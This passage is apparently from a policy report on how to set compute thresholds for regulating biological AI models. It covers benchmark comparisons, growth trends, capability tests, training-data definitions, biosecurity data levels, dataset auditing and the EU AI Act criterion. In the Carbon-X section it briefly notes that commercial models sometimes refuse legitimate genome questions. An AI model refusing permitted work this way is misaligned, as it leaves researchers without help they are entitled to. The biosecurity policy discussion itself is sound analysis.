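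| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tasks solved before tuning | Tasks solved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | 6.7 × 10^20 | 15% | 19% |
| ESM3, 7 billion | about 2.4 × 10^22 | 19% | 37% |
| ESM3, 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 27% | 66% |
| RFdiffusion | 2.14 × 10^20 | 48% | not tuned |

Within the ESM3 family, the larger models did better, and tuning widened the gap. Hayes and colleagues argue that large models may have latent abilities that simple prompting doesn't bring out. If so, testing a large model without tuning would understate what it can do, which is a reason to consider size. However, RFdiffusion solved far more tasks than the untuned 98-billion-parameter model, which used 5,000 times as much compute. Only the tuned version of that model beat RFdiffusion. All of these results are computational, and some of the designs would fail in a laboratory.

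How much a larger model helps also depends on the task. When the models predicted which parts of a protein touch each other, precision rose from 76 percent for the smallest to 82 and then 85 percent, so the second increase in size added half as much as the first. On the design problem after tuning, the second increase added more than the first. A protein model may stop improving at a task beyond a certain size, but that size may differ between tasks.

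Better methods can reduce the compute a model needs. On the same contact test, the 1.4-billion-parameter ESM3 slightly outperformed a 3-billion-parameter version of its predecessor, ESM2, using about 1/27 of the training compute. Part of the gain came from training on structures as well as sequences. Earlier AI models had predicted many of those structures, and ESM3's total excludes the compute used for those models.

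Other comparisons favour small, specialised tools more clearly. ProteinGym is a set of public benchmarks that compare a model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. Rivera found that GEMME, a lightweight program with a few easily understood parameters, ranked tenth of the 72 models with results on it, ahead of several much larger protein language models. Predicting the effect of a mutation is a narrow task, though, and GEMME cannot design a protein. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a review by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security non-profit, found that purpose-built tools were still outperforming large biological models on specific tasks. The large models still performed poorly on cases unlike their training data and on predicting the effects of mutations in viruses.

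Carbon-X suggests that the same is true of general-purpose models. According to 杨, it averaged 66.7 percent on five DNA benchmarks, almost matching the 67.5 percent of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at about 1/1,800 of the cost per question. GPT-6.1 Sol was still better at some of the harder tasks, such as judging complex insertions and deletions. It may also have lost some marks by refusing questions it could have answered, since commercial models sometimes refuse legitimate questions about genomes.

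### Growth and the later slowdown

A fixed compute threshold would soon apply to many more biological models if their training compute were growing quickly. Epoch AI's survey for the US order found that it had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 each year over six years. Epoch AI later expanded its dataset to more than 360 models, and *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that growth had slowed markedly after 2021.

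In its analysis of the new data, Epoch AI separates protein language models from specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which use about a tenth as much compute at the frontier. It estimates that compute has grown 3.7 times a year for the language models since May 2021, and 2.2 times a year for the specialised models since May 2022. These estimates rest on only 18 and 17 models, and their uncertainty ranges are 2.0 to 6.0 and 1.1 to 7.4 respectively. Fitting the trend to the ten largest models at each date instead of the four largest raises the estimate for specialised models from 2.2 to 4.3. It is also uncertain whether growth slowed, because a constant growth rate fitted some resampled versions of the data better.

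If the training compute of the largest biological models grew by a factor of 3.7 a year, it would take about three years to rise from Evo 2's level to 10^26 FLOP. It would take about two years at the fast end of the range and five and a half at the slow end. Until then, a common threshold of 10^26 would have no effect on biological models. The slowdown may mean that developers have found less to gain from scale, or just that few biology laboratories can afford larger runs, and growth figures alone are not enough to tell which.

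### The case against a compute threshold

Rivera wants policymakers to stop using compute thresholds for biological design tools altogether. Compute is easy to measure, but it is only indirectly related to harm, and in biology it is an unreliable guide to ability. Rivera's main example compares AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, with RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. Design arguably has more potential for harm, yet AlphaFold 3 exceeds 10^23 FLOP, while RFdiffusion used about 645 times less compute and falls far below that level.

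If a legislator responded by lowering the threshold to 10^20, the rule would be very hard to enforce. The 16 Nvidia chips in the MIRI team's example could train RFdiffusion in about seven and a half hours at 50 percent utilisation. The rule would also apply to many academic models that raise no concerns.

In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead calls it an open question how well compute tracks risk in biology, and expects a weaker relationship than for chatbots because biological tools differ so much from one another. Chatbots mostly do the same kind of thing at different levels of skill, but a program that predicts protein shapes and one that writes DNA do different things, so ranking them by size gives little indication of which is more dangerous.

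Halstead also notes that a handful of large companies make the leading chatbots, while many research groups in many countries make biological tools, often cheaply. A threshold low enough to cover those groups would require enough inspectors to oversee them all. When Halstead wrote, only three publicly known models appeared to exceed 10^23: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica, a language model trained partly on biological data.

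Villalobos and Atanasov found that fewer than 3 percent of the models in their dataset had safeguards such as filtered training data, risk evaluations or access controls. The most capable models, including ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more of them. A reporting threshold at 10^23 would therefore apply largely to developers who already take precautions and miss most of those who take none.

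### What a threshold can still do

Defenders of a compute threshold can concede most of this and still want one. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that compute may work best as an inexpensive first filter. In biology the filter would cost little, because few models exceed 10^23 FLOP and a report is inexpensive compared with a training run of that size. If a model turns out to pose no special danger, the regulator can say so and require nothing more.

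Larger models may also handle a wider range of tasks. RFdiffusion designs proteins, whereas the largest ESM3 can complete a sequence, predict a structure or propose a protein from keywords about its function. Brixi and colleagues report that Evo 2 can predict the effects of mutations in DNA, RNA and proteins without separate training for each. A broad model is harder to assess from its stated purpose, because users can adapt it to tasks its developers never considered. The ESM3 results after tuning suggest that the largest models benefit most from such adaptation. These are good reasons to want information about a large model, but they don't show that it is more dangerous than a small one built for a hazardous task.

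The filter argument works only if passing the filter doesn't count as official approval. A first filter that wrongly flags a harmless model wastes some time, and one that misses a dangerous model does no harm of its own if another rule can still apply to that model. The danger is a law that treats every model below 10^23 as safe. Such a law would have treated RFdiffusion, Evo 1 and the open version of ESM3 as safe. Evo 1's developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data, but Rivera notes that others trained the model on such genomes shortly after its release.

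### Capability thresholds

The main alternative is to regulate biological models by what they can do, which takes more work than choosing a number. Officials have to describe the attacks they want to prevent and identify which abilities would help an attacker carry them out. They must also decide at what level each ability becomes a concern and find a test that can detect it. Rivera would give much of this task to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, working with biologists, developers and security specialists. The list of abilities would need regular updates. Rivera cites two candidates from a National Academies report on AI in the life sciences: inferring from genetic data how harmful or transmissible a pathogen is, and generating new viruses that can reproduce.

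Such a rule would cover RFdiffusion despite its low compute if the list included protein design at a certain level of reliability. It would not cover a much larger model that lacked this ability. The rule would also keep working as methods improve, since an ability stays on the list however little compute a developer needs to achieve it.

Its weakness is the shortage of tests. Testers can give a chatbot multiple-choice questions, or measure whether people with access to it do better at relevant tasks than people without. Biological tools differ so much in their inputs and outputs that one test rarely suits two of them. Scientists have standard measures of performance, such as how closely a model's ranking of mutations matches laboratory results, but it is hard to convert a model's skill at biology into an estimate of risk. Rivera therefore asks for dedicated funding to develop tests, including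 studies of whether a tool would help a non-expert.

Testing biological tools can itself be dangerous. Halstead explains that testers usually ask whether a chatbot will reveal dangerous information that experts already have. To test a biological tool the same way, they might have to produce information that nobody has, then make and study a hazardous organism to check whether the tool was right. Halstead proposes that governments start instead with regular reviews of published research. Officials would list the abilities that concern them and look for evidence that existing tools have them. They would keep the results confidential, since even a summary of published work can draw attention to dangerous abilities.

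In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, an attempt at a broad assessment of existing tools. It rates them by how much their capabilities could contribute to misuse, rather than by training compute. An index like this can direct a regulator to a small but worrying tool. It comes too late to control a tool whose weights are already public, but it can show which kinds of model need a check before the next release.

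Evo 2's developers found a safer way to test at least some abilities, one that didn't require anyone to make a virus. They had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, from the training data, and they tested whether the exclusion had worked. The model was bad at predicting the genomes of such viruses, and its judgements of mutations in human-virus proteins did not correlate with existing laboratory measurements. When the developers deliberately tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. Brixi and colleagues observe that there are few empirical risk assessments of this kind, and they warn that further training for a specific task could undo the protection. If a model's weights are public, testers would therefore have to test the released version and also estimate what it could do after a modest amount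 of retraining on the missing data.

A capability threshold also has a timing problem, because nobody can test a model before training it. Rivera suggests two points at which the US government could intervene. Companies could submit models with potentially worrying capabilities for testing before release. Institutions could review a publicly funded project before it receives its grant if they expect it to produce such a model. The second idea is especially useful for biology, where many developers are academics, because a grant application describes a model's intended use before anyone has trained it, however little compute it will need.

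### Disagreement about the real-world risk

How much burden these rules should impose depends on how dangerous the tools are, and specialists disagree about that, as Qureshi and colleagues summarise. Peppin and colleagues (2025) judge that current biological tools, though highly capable, are unlikely to increase the real-world risk, and note that few robust models of biological risk exist to test such claims against. Other researchers think it highly likely that AI will significantly help people who want to develop biological or chemical weapons.

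Part of the disagreement is about how much easing some steps of an attack raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds. An attack is a series of steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and every step has to succeed. Qureshi and colleagues identify seven steps and judge, using ratings they describe as subjective, that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. They also cite mathematical work by Sandberg and Nelson (2020), which found that easing several steps raises the chance of success even if no single tool transforms the whole process. If the steps are independent, the overall chance is the product of the individual chances, so doubling the chance at two steps multiplies the total by four. But if a step that AI does not help with succeeds only once in ten thousand attempts, the total stays below one in ten thousand. People who doubt the risk usually have such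 a step in mind, most often the laboratory work.

Several protein designers made that argument themselves at a workshop in January 2025. They said that a design on a computer is not a hazard, and that finding one that works takes extensive physical testing. Rivera accepts this for now but expects better tools to reduce the testing needed. The screening of DNA orders, the main barrier between a design and a physical molecule, is also imperfect. One study found that several popular screening programs missed more than 10 percent of the worrying sequences that AI had redesigned. The programs' developers have since updated them.

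Halstead thinks most biological tools pose limited risks, noting that thousands of people can already make viruses without AI. The concern is that a few tools could help experts create something worse than any known pathogen. Halstead thought novices lacked the programming and scientific knowledge to use the tools, but that a general-purpose AI system might eventually operate the tools for them. The programming barrier is now lower. Users of Carbon-X can enter a piece of DNA and ask about it in ordinary language. In tests on legitimate genomic tasks reported by 杨, connecting Carbon-X to the general-purpose model Kimi K3 raised Kimi K3's DNA score by 11.1 percentage points. That increase is weak evidence about whether the combination could help someone make a weapon.

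Nobody has shown that a biological model has made an attack more feasible in practice, but without good tests, nobody has ruled it out. This uncertainty favours duties that are easy to comply with and easy to tighten, and is a poor basis for banning models above a certain size.

### Choosing a figure

Of the three figures in the table, 10^23 is the best choice for a reporting threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would cover none of the models in the table, and 10^24 would omit AlphaFold 3 and xTrimoPGLM-100B. The largest ESM3 exceeds 10^24 by only 7 percent, so an estimate accurate enough for the Commission could put it on either side of that threshold. A threshold of 10^23 covers a small group of large models, most of which have broad uses, and places no burden on everyone else. The reasons for choosing it are administrative, since the evidence does not show that biological models become dangerous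 at 10^23.

A second trigger should require developers to report any model, whatever its training compute, that is designed for or performs well at one of a short list of hazardous tasks. The law should also state that a compute total below 10^23 creates no presumption of safety. For adapted models, the total should include both the original and the further training. Otherwise, a developer could start with a large public model and report only the last stage.

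A ban at the same figure would be much harder to defend. It would have prohibited AlphaFold 3 and the larger Evo 2 while permitting RFdiffusion. Even a general cap of 10^24, like the one in the MIRI draft, would make the largest ESM3 and Evo 2 models illegal unless the treaty body granted an exemption. If the drafters want to stop a hazardous biological model before training, they should base the prohibition on the model's intended task and data, and use the compute figure only to decide who must file plans in advance.

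The threshold will need regular review, and reviewers will have reasons both to raise and to lower it. As models grow, a fixed threshold covers more of them, so it may need to rise to keep the number of reports manageable. Better methods are a reason to lower it, as with a general cap, because they let models reach the same capabilities with less compute. A working list of hazardous capabilities would reduce the need to lower it, because the list would cover efficient small models directly. Without such a list, raising the threshold would reduce paperwork but miss more of the hazardous tools.

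## Defining the class by training data

A threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models needs a definition of a biological model. The obvious approach is a data-composition test, which classifies a model by the share or amount of a given kind of data in its training set. The test suits regulators because the data exists before training begins, so they can inspect it in time to stop a run.

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) used such a test but did not specify what share of the training data counts as "primarily", what unit to measure it in, or which stage of training it covers. A replacement would have to define all three, as well as which data counts as biological.

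### What counts as biological data

The narrowest definition covers only sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. Sequences are easy to recognise, but many biological models also learn from other data. AlphaFold and RFdiffusion learned from three-dimensional protein structures, which Epoch AI treats as a separate type of data, and RFdiffusion's developers could have argued that sequences were not its primary data. A definition should therefore include structures, whether measured in a laboratory or predicted by an AI model. By Epoch's count, two public databases hold nearly a billion predicted structures, while the main database of experimental structures holds about 213,000.

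Annotations are notes and measurements about a sequence, such as what a protein does or how a mutation changes it. They exist for only a small part of the known sequences, but they may matter most for misuse. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) assumes that measurements of how viruses behave are particularly relevant to dangerous capabilities, because that behaviour is hard to predict from the genome alone. A rule that counted only sequences would leave out these measurements, which may be the more sensitive data.

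The broadest definition adds scientific papers about biology. Meta's science model Galactica shows how much difference this makes. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) lists the size of every source in the model's 106 billion tokens of training data. The protein database UniProt supplied 0.6 billion tokens and the gene database RefSeq 0.1 billion, together 0.7 percent of the total. Four collections of biomedical papers and abstracts supplied about 29 billion more. Counting them as biological data raises the share to 28 percent. Another 22 billion tokens came from Semantic Scholar, an index that covers all of science. If all of those papers were about biology, the share would be about 49 percent.

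Scientific papers are better left out of the definition. Nearly every large language model is trained on many of them, and they help it learn to write and reason as well as to understand biology. NIST, the US standards agency, listed "foundation models trained using chemical and/or biological data" among its examples of chemical and biological AI models in a 2024 request for information. Taken literally, that phrase covers almost every chatbot. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) accepted most of the agency's definition, but pointed out that the definition covers many models that need no safety measures.

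Some documents mix the two kinds of data. A UniProt entry in Galactica's training set contains a protein's sequence, a description of what the protein does, and citations of papers about it. The simplest rule is to count the whole document if it contains a sequence above some minimum length. Without the minimum, a paper that quotes a short stretch of DNA in its methods section would count too.

### How the unit changes the result

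Suppose a developer trains a model on one trillion letters of DNA and 0.8 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Whether the model is "primarily" biological depends on how the developer measures the data.

| Unit | DNA | Text | DNA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, one DNA letter per token | 1 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 56% |
| Tokens, six DNA letters per token | 0.17 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 17% |
| Bytes, everything stored as plain text | 1 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 24% |
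| Bytes, DNA compressed to four letters per byte | 0.25 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 7% |

The byte figures assume that a text token averages four characters. The underlying data is the same in every row. Grouping six letters into a token is an ordinary design choice, because DNA has four letters and so there are only 4^6, or 4,096, possible groups, fewer than the number of tokens in a typical language model's vocabulary. A developer could choose the second row just to avoid the class. Three letters of DNA code for one amino acid, the building block of a protein, so the same gene also takes up three times as many letters when the developer stores it as DNA instead of as amino acids.

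Counting examples is even worse. Galactica's training set includes RefSeq as 69 documents, averaging well over a million tokens each, and 21 million PubMed abstracts, averaging around 240 tokens each. The genomes would make up almost none of the total if measured by number of documents.

Compute is the best available unit because the developer has to estimate it anyway and it applies equally to DNA, protein structures and English. For a dense model, the operations spent on a dataset are 6 × P × D, where D now counts only that dataset's tokens. Compute also reflects repetition. Galactica's developers went through their data about 4.25 times, totaling 450 billion tokens, and a developer can repeat some sources more often than others. If a dataset makes up 5 percent of the unique tokens but the model sees it ten times and everything else once, it accounts for 34 percent of the training compute.

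Grouping letters still lowers the number of operations. A model with 20 billion parameters uses 1.2 × 10^23 operations to train on a trillion letters of DNA if each letter is a token, but only 2 × 10^22 if each token contains six letters. This reduction is real, like any other gain in efficiency, because the computer does a sixth of the arithmetic, and the regulator can respond to it when reviewing the threshold. Under a share test, however, the same choice can take a model out of the class regardless of its size.

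### The meaning of "primarily"

"Primarily" most naturally means more than half. It could also mean the largest single category, so a model trained on 40 percent DNA, 35 percent text and 25 percent computer code would qualify. The Commerce Department never settled the question, because its proposed reporting rule left out biological models.

Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, which the youth organisation sent to the department about that proposal, shows what is wrong with the majority reading by comparing two models. The first model's training data is 60 percent biological and the second's is 40 percent, but the second has twice as much data in total. If the first was trained on 100 units of data, 60 of them were biological, compared with 80 of the second's 200. Only the first model is in the class, although the second was trained on a third more biological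 data.

Galactica was Epoch's example of a model that slips through this gap. Its training took

6 × (120 × 10^9) × (450 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

which is more than three times the order's biological threshold.

Galactica illustrates how the wording can leave a model out, but leaving it out was arguably the right result. Its developers included only about half a million of UniProt's 227 million proteins so that the model would not focus on sequences at the expense of language. If the model saw every source equally often, training on UniProt and RefSeq together took about 2 × 10^21 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold, and some of those operations went to the text of the annotations.

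Epoch's larger case, a 10^25 FLOP model whose training data includes every known protein sequence, is more worrying. Such a model typically learns from about ten trillion tokens. There are roughly 7 billion known sequences, though the count is approximate because the databases overlap. At an average of 200 amino acids each and one token per amino acid, they come to 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14 percent of the training data.

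The average of 200 seems reasonable, if slightly low. Most entries from environmental samples, which supply the bulk of the 7 billion, are missing one end of the protein. The training set of ESM3 had 771 billion tokens for about 2.8 billion natural proteins, or about 275 per protein, though some of those tokens represent structures and functions. At 300 amino acids each, the 7 billion sequences would be 2.1 trillion tokens, or 21 percent. The compute for proteins alone is therefore between

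0.14 × 10^25 = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

and

0.21 × 10^25 = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

At either end of the range, the developer uses more compute on protein data than it took to train the largest ESM3 model, and at least 14 times the order's threshold. Yet the order would not have required a report. It is not yet known whether training on proteins works as well in a language model as in a dedicated protein model, but the purpose of a reporting rule is to learn about such models.

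### Share tests and absolute tests

Replacing "primarily" with a percentage would partly repair a share test. A threshold of 10 percent would put Epoch's hypothetical model in the class. The alternative is an absolute test, which counts only the operations spent on the listed data. Encode Justice suggested a fixed percentage and a fixed quantity of data, and called both imperfect. A quantity of data alone ignores the size of the model, which a count of operations takes into account. A network with 100 million parameters could be trained on a trillion letters of DNA with only 6 × 10^20 operations.

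The next table applies both tests to two real models and three invented ones. The share test here covers models trained with more than 10^23 operations in total if more than half of those operations were on biological sequences. The absolute test covers models trained with more than 10^23 operations on biological sequences.

| Model | Total FLOP | FLOP on sequences | Share test | Absolute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
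| Evo 2, larger version | 2.25 × 10^24 | nearly all | Covered | Covered |
| Galactica | 3.2 × 10^23 | about 2 × 10^21 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Language model with all known proteins | 10^25 | 1.4 to 2.1 × 10^24 | Not covered | Covered |
| Protein model with added text | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^23 | Not covered | Covered |
| Language model with 0.05% sequences | 10^26 | 5 × 10^22 | Not covered | Not covered |

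A developer could cheaply escape a share test by adding text to the training data, as in the example of the protein model. The model needs 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP without the text, and training it on slightly more text than protein lowers the protein share to 48 percent. At the MIRI team's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, training on the text costs around $160,000 and may even improve the model.

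A share test requires almost no work from developers of ordinary language models. None of their models comes near 50 percent sequence data, or even 10 percent, unless the developer adds sequence databases on purpose, and a quick look at the list of sources would confirm this. An absolute test requires more work. A language model trained with 10^26 operations crosses the 10^23 threshold if sequences make up a thousandth of its training, and one trained with 10^27 crosses it at a ten-thousandth. Web pages, code repositories and the supplements to papers all contain some sequences, so developers of the largest models would have to search for them to know which side of the threshold their models were on.

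If the law also counted papers, nearly all of these developers would exceed the threshold. If a model trained with 10^26 operations learns from 20 trillion tokens, including the 29 billion tokens of biomedical papers collected for Galactica, one pass through those papers takes about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. The absolute test is therefore practical only with a narrow list of data.

The burden is small with a narrow list and a general reporting threshold of 10^26, like the one in the 2023 order. Developers above 10^26 must report in any case. Below 10^26, a model that spends less than a thousandth of its compute on sequences cannot reach 10^23, so the regulator could accept a short statement from any developer who has added no biological database. Only developers who had deliberately trained on biology would then need to give detailed accounts, and a regulator wants to hear from them. The absolute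 test is the better choice for a stricter biological threshold.

A share test has a worse defect under a compute cap that exempts scientific models, because developers then want their models to qualify. A company could train a model with 10^25 operations, 51 percent of them on DNA and the rest on text, and claim the exemption for a primarily biological model. The text training would use 4.9 × 10^24 operations, nearly five times the total that the MIRI draft allows for any unexempted model.

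The exemption could set an absolute limit on training with data from outside the exempt field, for instance by requiring that operations on that data stay below the general cap. An exempt model would then get no more training on general data than an ordinary model may lawfully have. Papers about biology would have to count as general data, however specialised their subject. Otherwise, a developer could train a large language model on scientific literature and call it a biology model.

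### Later stages of training

Developers often train a model in stages, which different teams may carry out. The order referred to how a model "was trained" without saying whether that included adaptation after the main run. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) defined training more clearly, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. The proposal applied this definition only to the general threshold, but a biological rule could use it too.

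A share test gives odd results whichever stages it covers. If the language model behind Carbon-X had been trained on ten trillion tokens, the later stage of 300 billion tokens would be about 3 percent of the total, so a test of the whole history would not classify the model as biological. A test of the last stage alone has the opposite fault, because it might label even a small tuning project biological. Epoch's dataset includes one such project, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters that its developers tuned on instructions about proteins.

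An absolute test avoids the choice, because operations on the listed data accumulate from one stage to the next. If the original developer used 6 × 10^22 operations on sequences and a second team uses 5 × 10^22 more, the adapted model is over 10^23 and the second team has to report. But the second team can calculate this total only if it knows the first figure. As Rivera notes, even developers who release their weights usually keep the details of their training data secret. The law should therefore require anyone who publishes a large model to state how many operations its training used on listed data, a figure that would reveal little of commercial value.

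Even a correct running total of operations can miss a small but important final stage of training. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the developers of an open genomic model excluded some data from its training, and that later training on that data partly undid the exclusions. A regulator should therefore not assume that a published model permanently lacks an ability just because the relevant data was left out of its original training. Anyone who trains an existing model on sensitive data should have duties of their own, and for these duties the kind of data matters much more than the number of operations.

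### Classifying data by hazard

All the tests so far treat a billion letters of sequence from soil bacteria the same as a billion from dangerous viruses. Most biological data is closer to the soil bacteria. Epoch found that 97 percent of the entries in UniProt's main database come from cellular organisms and only 2 percent from viruses, only some of which are known pathogens. A model can therefore be trained on sequences with 10^23 operations and hardly any sensitive data, while a much smaller one can be trained mostly on sensitive data.

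Bloomfield and colleagues propose classifying the data itself into five Biosecurity Data Levels, which are named after the safety levels of biological laboratories but are otherwise unrelated to them.

| Level | Data that could teach a model about | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biology | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access with logs |
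| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Virus variants more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure computing facility and take away only results that had passed a check. *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, estimates that the restrictions would affect about 1 percent of biological data. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

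The framework governs who may obtain newly created data, not which models developers must report. A compute rule could still use its levels, without limiting them to new data. Restricting access to a virus genome that has been on public servers for years would achieve little, but a law can require developers to declare that they trained on it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had already suggested a similar trigger in 2024. It proposed scrutiny for any biological model that was trained on highly sensitive data, exceeded 10^23 operations, or had a worrying capability claimed by its developer. A small model trained on sensitive data would therefore qualify even if it was far below the compute threshold.

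The proposal assumes that a model needs data closely related to an ability in order to acquire it, which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. The results from ESM3 and Evo 2, which did badly on viruses after their developers left out viral data, support this assumption. But several models already predict from sequences how well viruses function, without the laboratory measurements that the framework places at higher levels. If large models can work out the sensitive facts from data at BDL-0 or BDL-1, the levels will need revision.

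The definitions are also too vague for a law. Each of the four restricted levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a model to learn something. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research policy for using the same phrase, because it leaves scientists to guess how a rule applies to them. They propose an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into a list of virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data. Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline, with a right of appeal. A compute rule should refer to that list rather than the general descriptions.

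The framework's exception for outbreaks needs adjustment before it can be used in a compute law. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, so that researchers everywhere can work on it quickly. If a reporting duty automatically followed the list of restricted data, a model's status could change during training. Fixing the classification on the day a run begins would solve this. A regulator may want to keep the reporting duty during an outbreak anyway, since reporting does not stop anyone from using the data.

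### Auditing a dataset

A data-composition test depends on reliable evidence of what data the developer used. An audit can start with a manifest, which lists every source with its version, its size and how many times the model was trained on it. Taylor and colleagues published most of this information for Galactica in a few short tables, so it is not unreasonable to ask for. Companies that consider their data a trade secret could show the manifest to an inspector in confidence. The inspector would also need the code that prepares the data, because DNA is easy to recognise when written in its four letters but hard to recognise once converted to numbers.

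Random sampling can then test whether the manifest is true. To check whether sequences make up more than half of the training data, an inspector can classify 10,000 randomly drawn pieces of equal length. This estimates the share to within about one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. An absolute test for a model trained with 10^26 operations must detect a share of 0.1 percent, which requires a larger sample. At that share, about 1,000 of a million pieces would contain sequences, give or take about 60. Software can classify the pieces at modest cost.

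Sampling cannot show that a small hazardous dataset is absent. If an inspector checks a million random pieces and finds nothing hazardous, hazardous material could still make up as much as three millionths of the dataset. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, that is 30 million tokens, enough for 150,000 proteins of 200 amino acids. To look for specific material, the inspector has to check the whole dataset against a reference list, much as companies that make DNA screen their orders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked the US government to develop tools for detecting highly sensitive data in training sets, and security to protect those tools.

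A developer could also show the inspector one dataset and train on another. To detect this, the inspector can have the developer save copies of the model during training, pick two consecutive copies at random, and repeat the training between them with the declared data. If the result differs from the later copy by more than small numerical differences, something else went into the model. Repeating 1 percent of a run takes 1 percent of its compute, which is a small amount for a protein model but a large one for a language model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would already receive all the code and data before a run in the approval tier, so they would mainly need to confirm that the developer used only what it had submitted.

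Suppliers of data at the higher hazard levels can provide a second set of records. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend tamper-proof logs of who obtained which dataset and when, which an inspector could compare with a developer's manifest. They also suggest hidden markers in the data to identify leaked copies, but say these do not yet reliably survive editing. Neither method helps with public databases that anyone can download anonymously.

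Older models are the hardest to audit, because their developers may have kept no manifest and no intermediate copies. The law can specify in advance how to count data that nobody can account for. Such data should count as biological under a stricter threshold for biology, unless the developer can show otherwise, and as general text under an exemption from a cap.

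## Defining the class by what the model produces and can do

A regulator who does not want to audit training data can instead classify a model by its outputs and abilities, as the European Union does in the AI Act. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The Act has no specific exemption for weather or protein models, but this definition excludes them from the duties for general-purpose models if they are not general.

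### The Commission's guidelines

The Act leaves open how much generality is "significant" and how many tasks make a "wide range". The European Commission decided it could not precisely list the required capabilities, because models and their uses vary too much. It also wanted a test that many developers could apply with little effort. Its guidelines of July 2025 therefore rely on training compute and the kind of output, both of which a developer already knows. A model meets the criterion if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (text, including computer code, or audio, including speech), or images or video from text.

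The figure of 10^23 FLOP is based on Recital 98, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of the EU AI Act. It suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission derived the figure by estimating how much compute it typically takes to train such a model. By the usual formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

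An earlier working paper used 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because its example models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

The Commission accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range of uses than language models, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of picture on request. The only reason it gives for leaving out other outputs, such as molecules or air pressure maps, is that nothing else gives a model as wide a range of capabilities as language.

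The Commission expects to correct the result only in exceptional cases, when a model turns out to be narrower or more versatile than the criterion suggests. Most of its examples are models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and it treats all of the following as out of scope.

| Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Does it meet the output criterion? | Why it is out of scope |
|---|---|---|
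| Transcribing speech | Yes, it writes text | Narrow set of tasks |
| Reading text aloud | Yes, it generates speech | Narrow set of tasks |
| Composing music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, it sings words | Narrow set of tasks |
| Generating sound effects | Yes, though its speech is poor | Narrow set of tasks |
| Sharpening images or filling in missing parts | Yes, in the Commission's view | Narrow set of tasks |
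| Playing chess or video games | No | No listed output, and a narrow set of tasks |
| Modelling weather patterns or physical systems | No | No listed output, and a narrow set of tasks |

The entry on images doesn't fit the wording of the criterion. A program that sharpens a photograph starts from an image, while the criterion mentions only images generated from text. The Commission reaches the same result either way, but anyone who copies the rule should specify whether the input matters as well as the output.

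The Commission also excludes a weather model only if it can competently perform just a narrow set of tasks. A model of physical systems that proved useful for many unrelated purposes could still be general-purpose.

An inspector enforcing a compute cap can apply the output criterion before training, because a network's design determines whether it will produce words or grids of temperatures. The correction for capability is harder to apply in advance, because it depends on what the finished model can do.

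The Commission has a procedure for a similar problem at the higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers must estimate their compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will cross the threshold. They may argue that the model will not match the most advanced models, using benchmark scores forecast from scaling analyses as evidence. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify it again. A treaty body could use nearly the same procedure for an exemption from a cap, except that training would have to wait for the decision.

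### The rule in 2026

The criterion was unchanged in mid-2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, still gives the threshold as 10^23. It dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026. The second date is probably a slip rather than a sign of a new version, since it is exactly a year after the original guidelines. The update also covers the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July, and lists no change to the definition of a general-purpose model.

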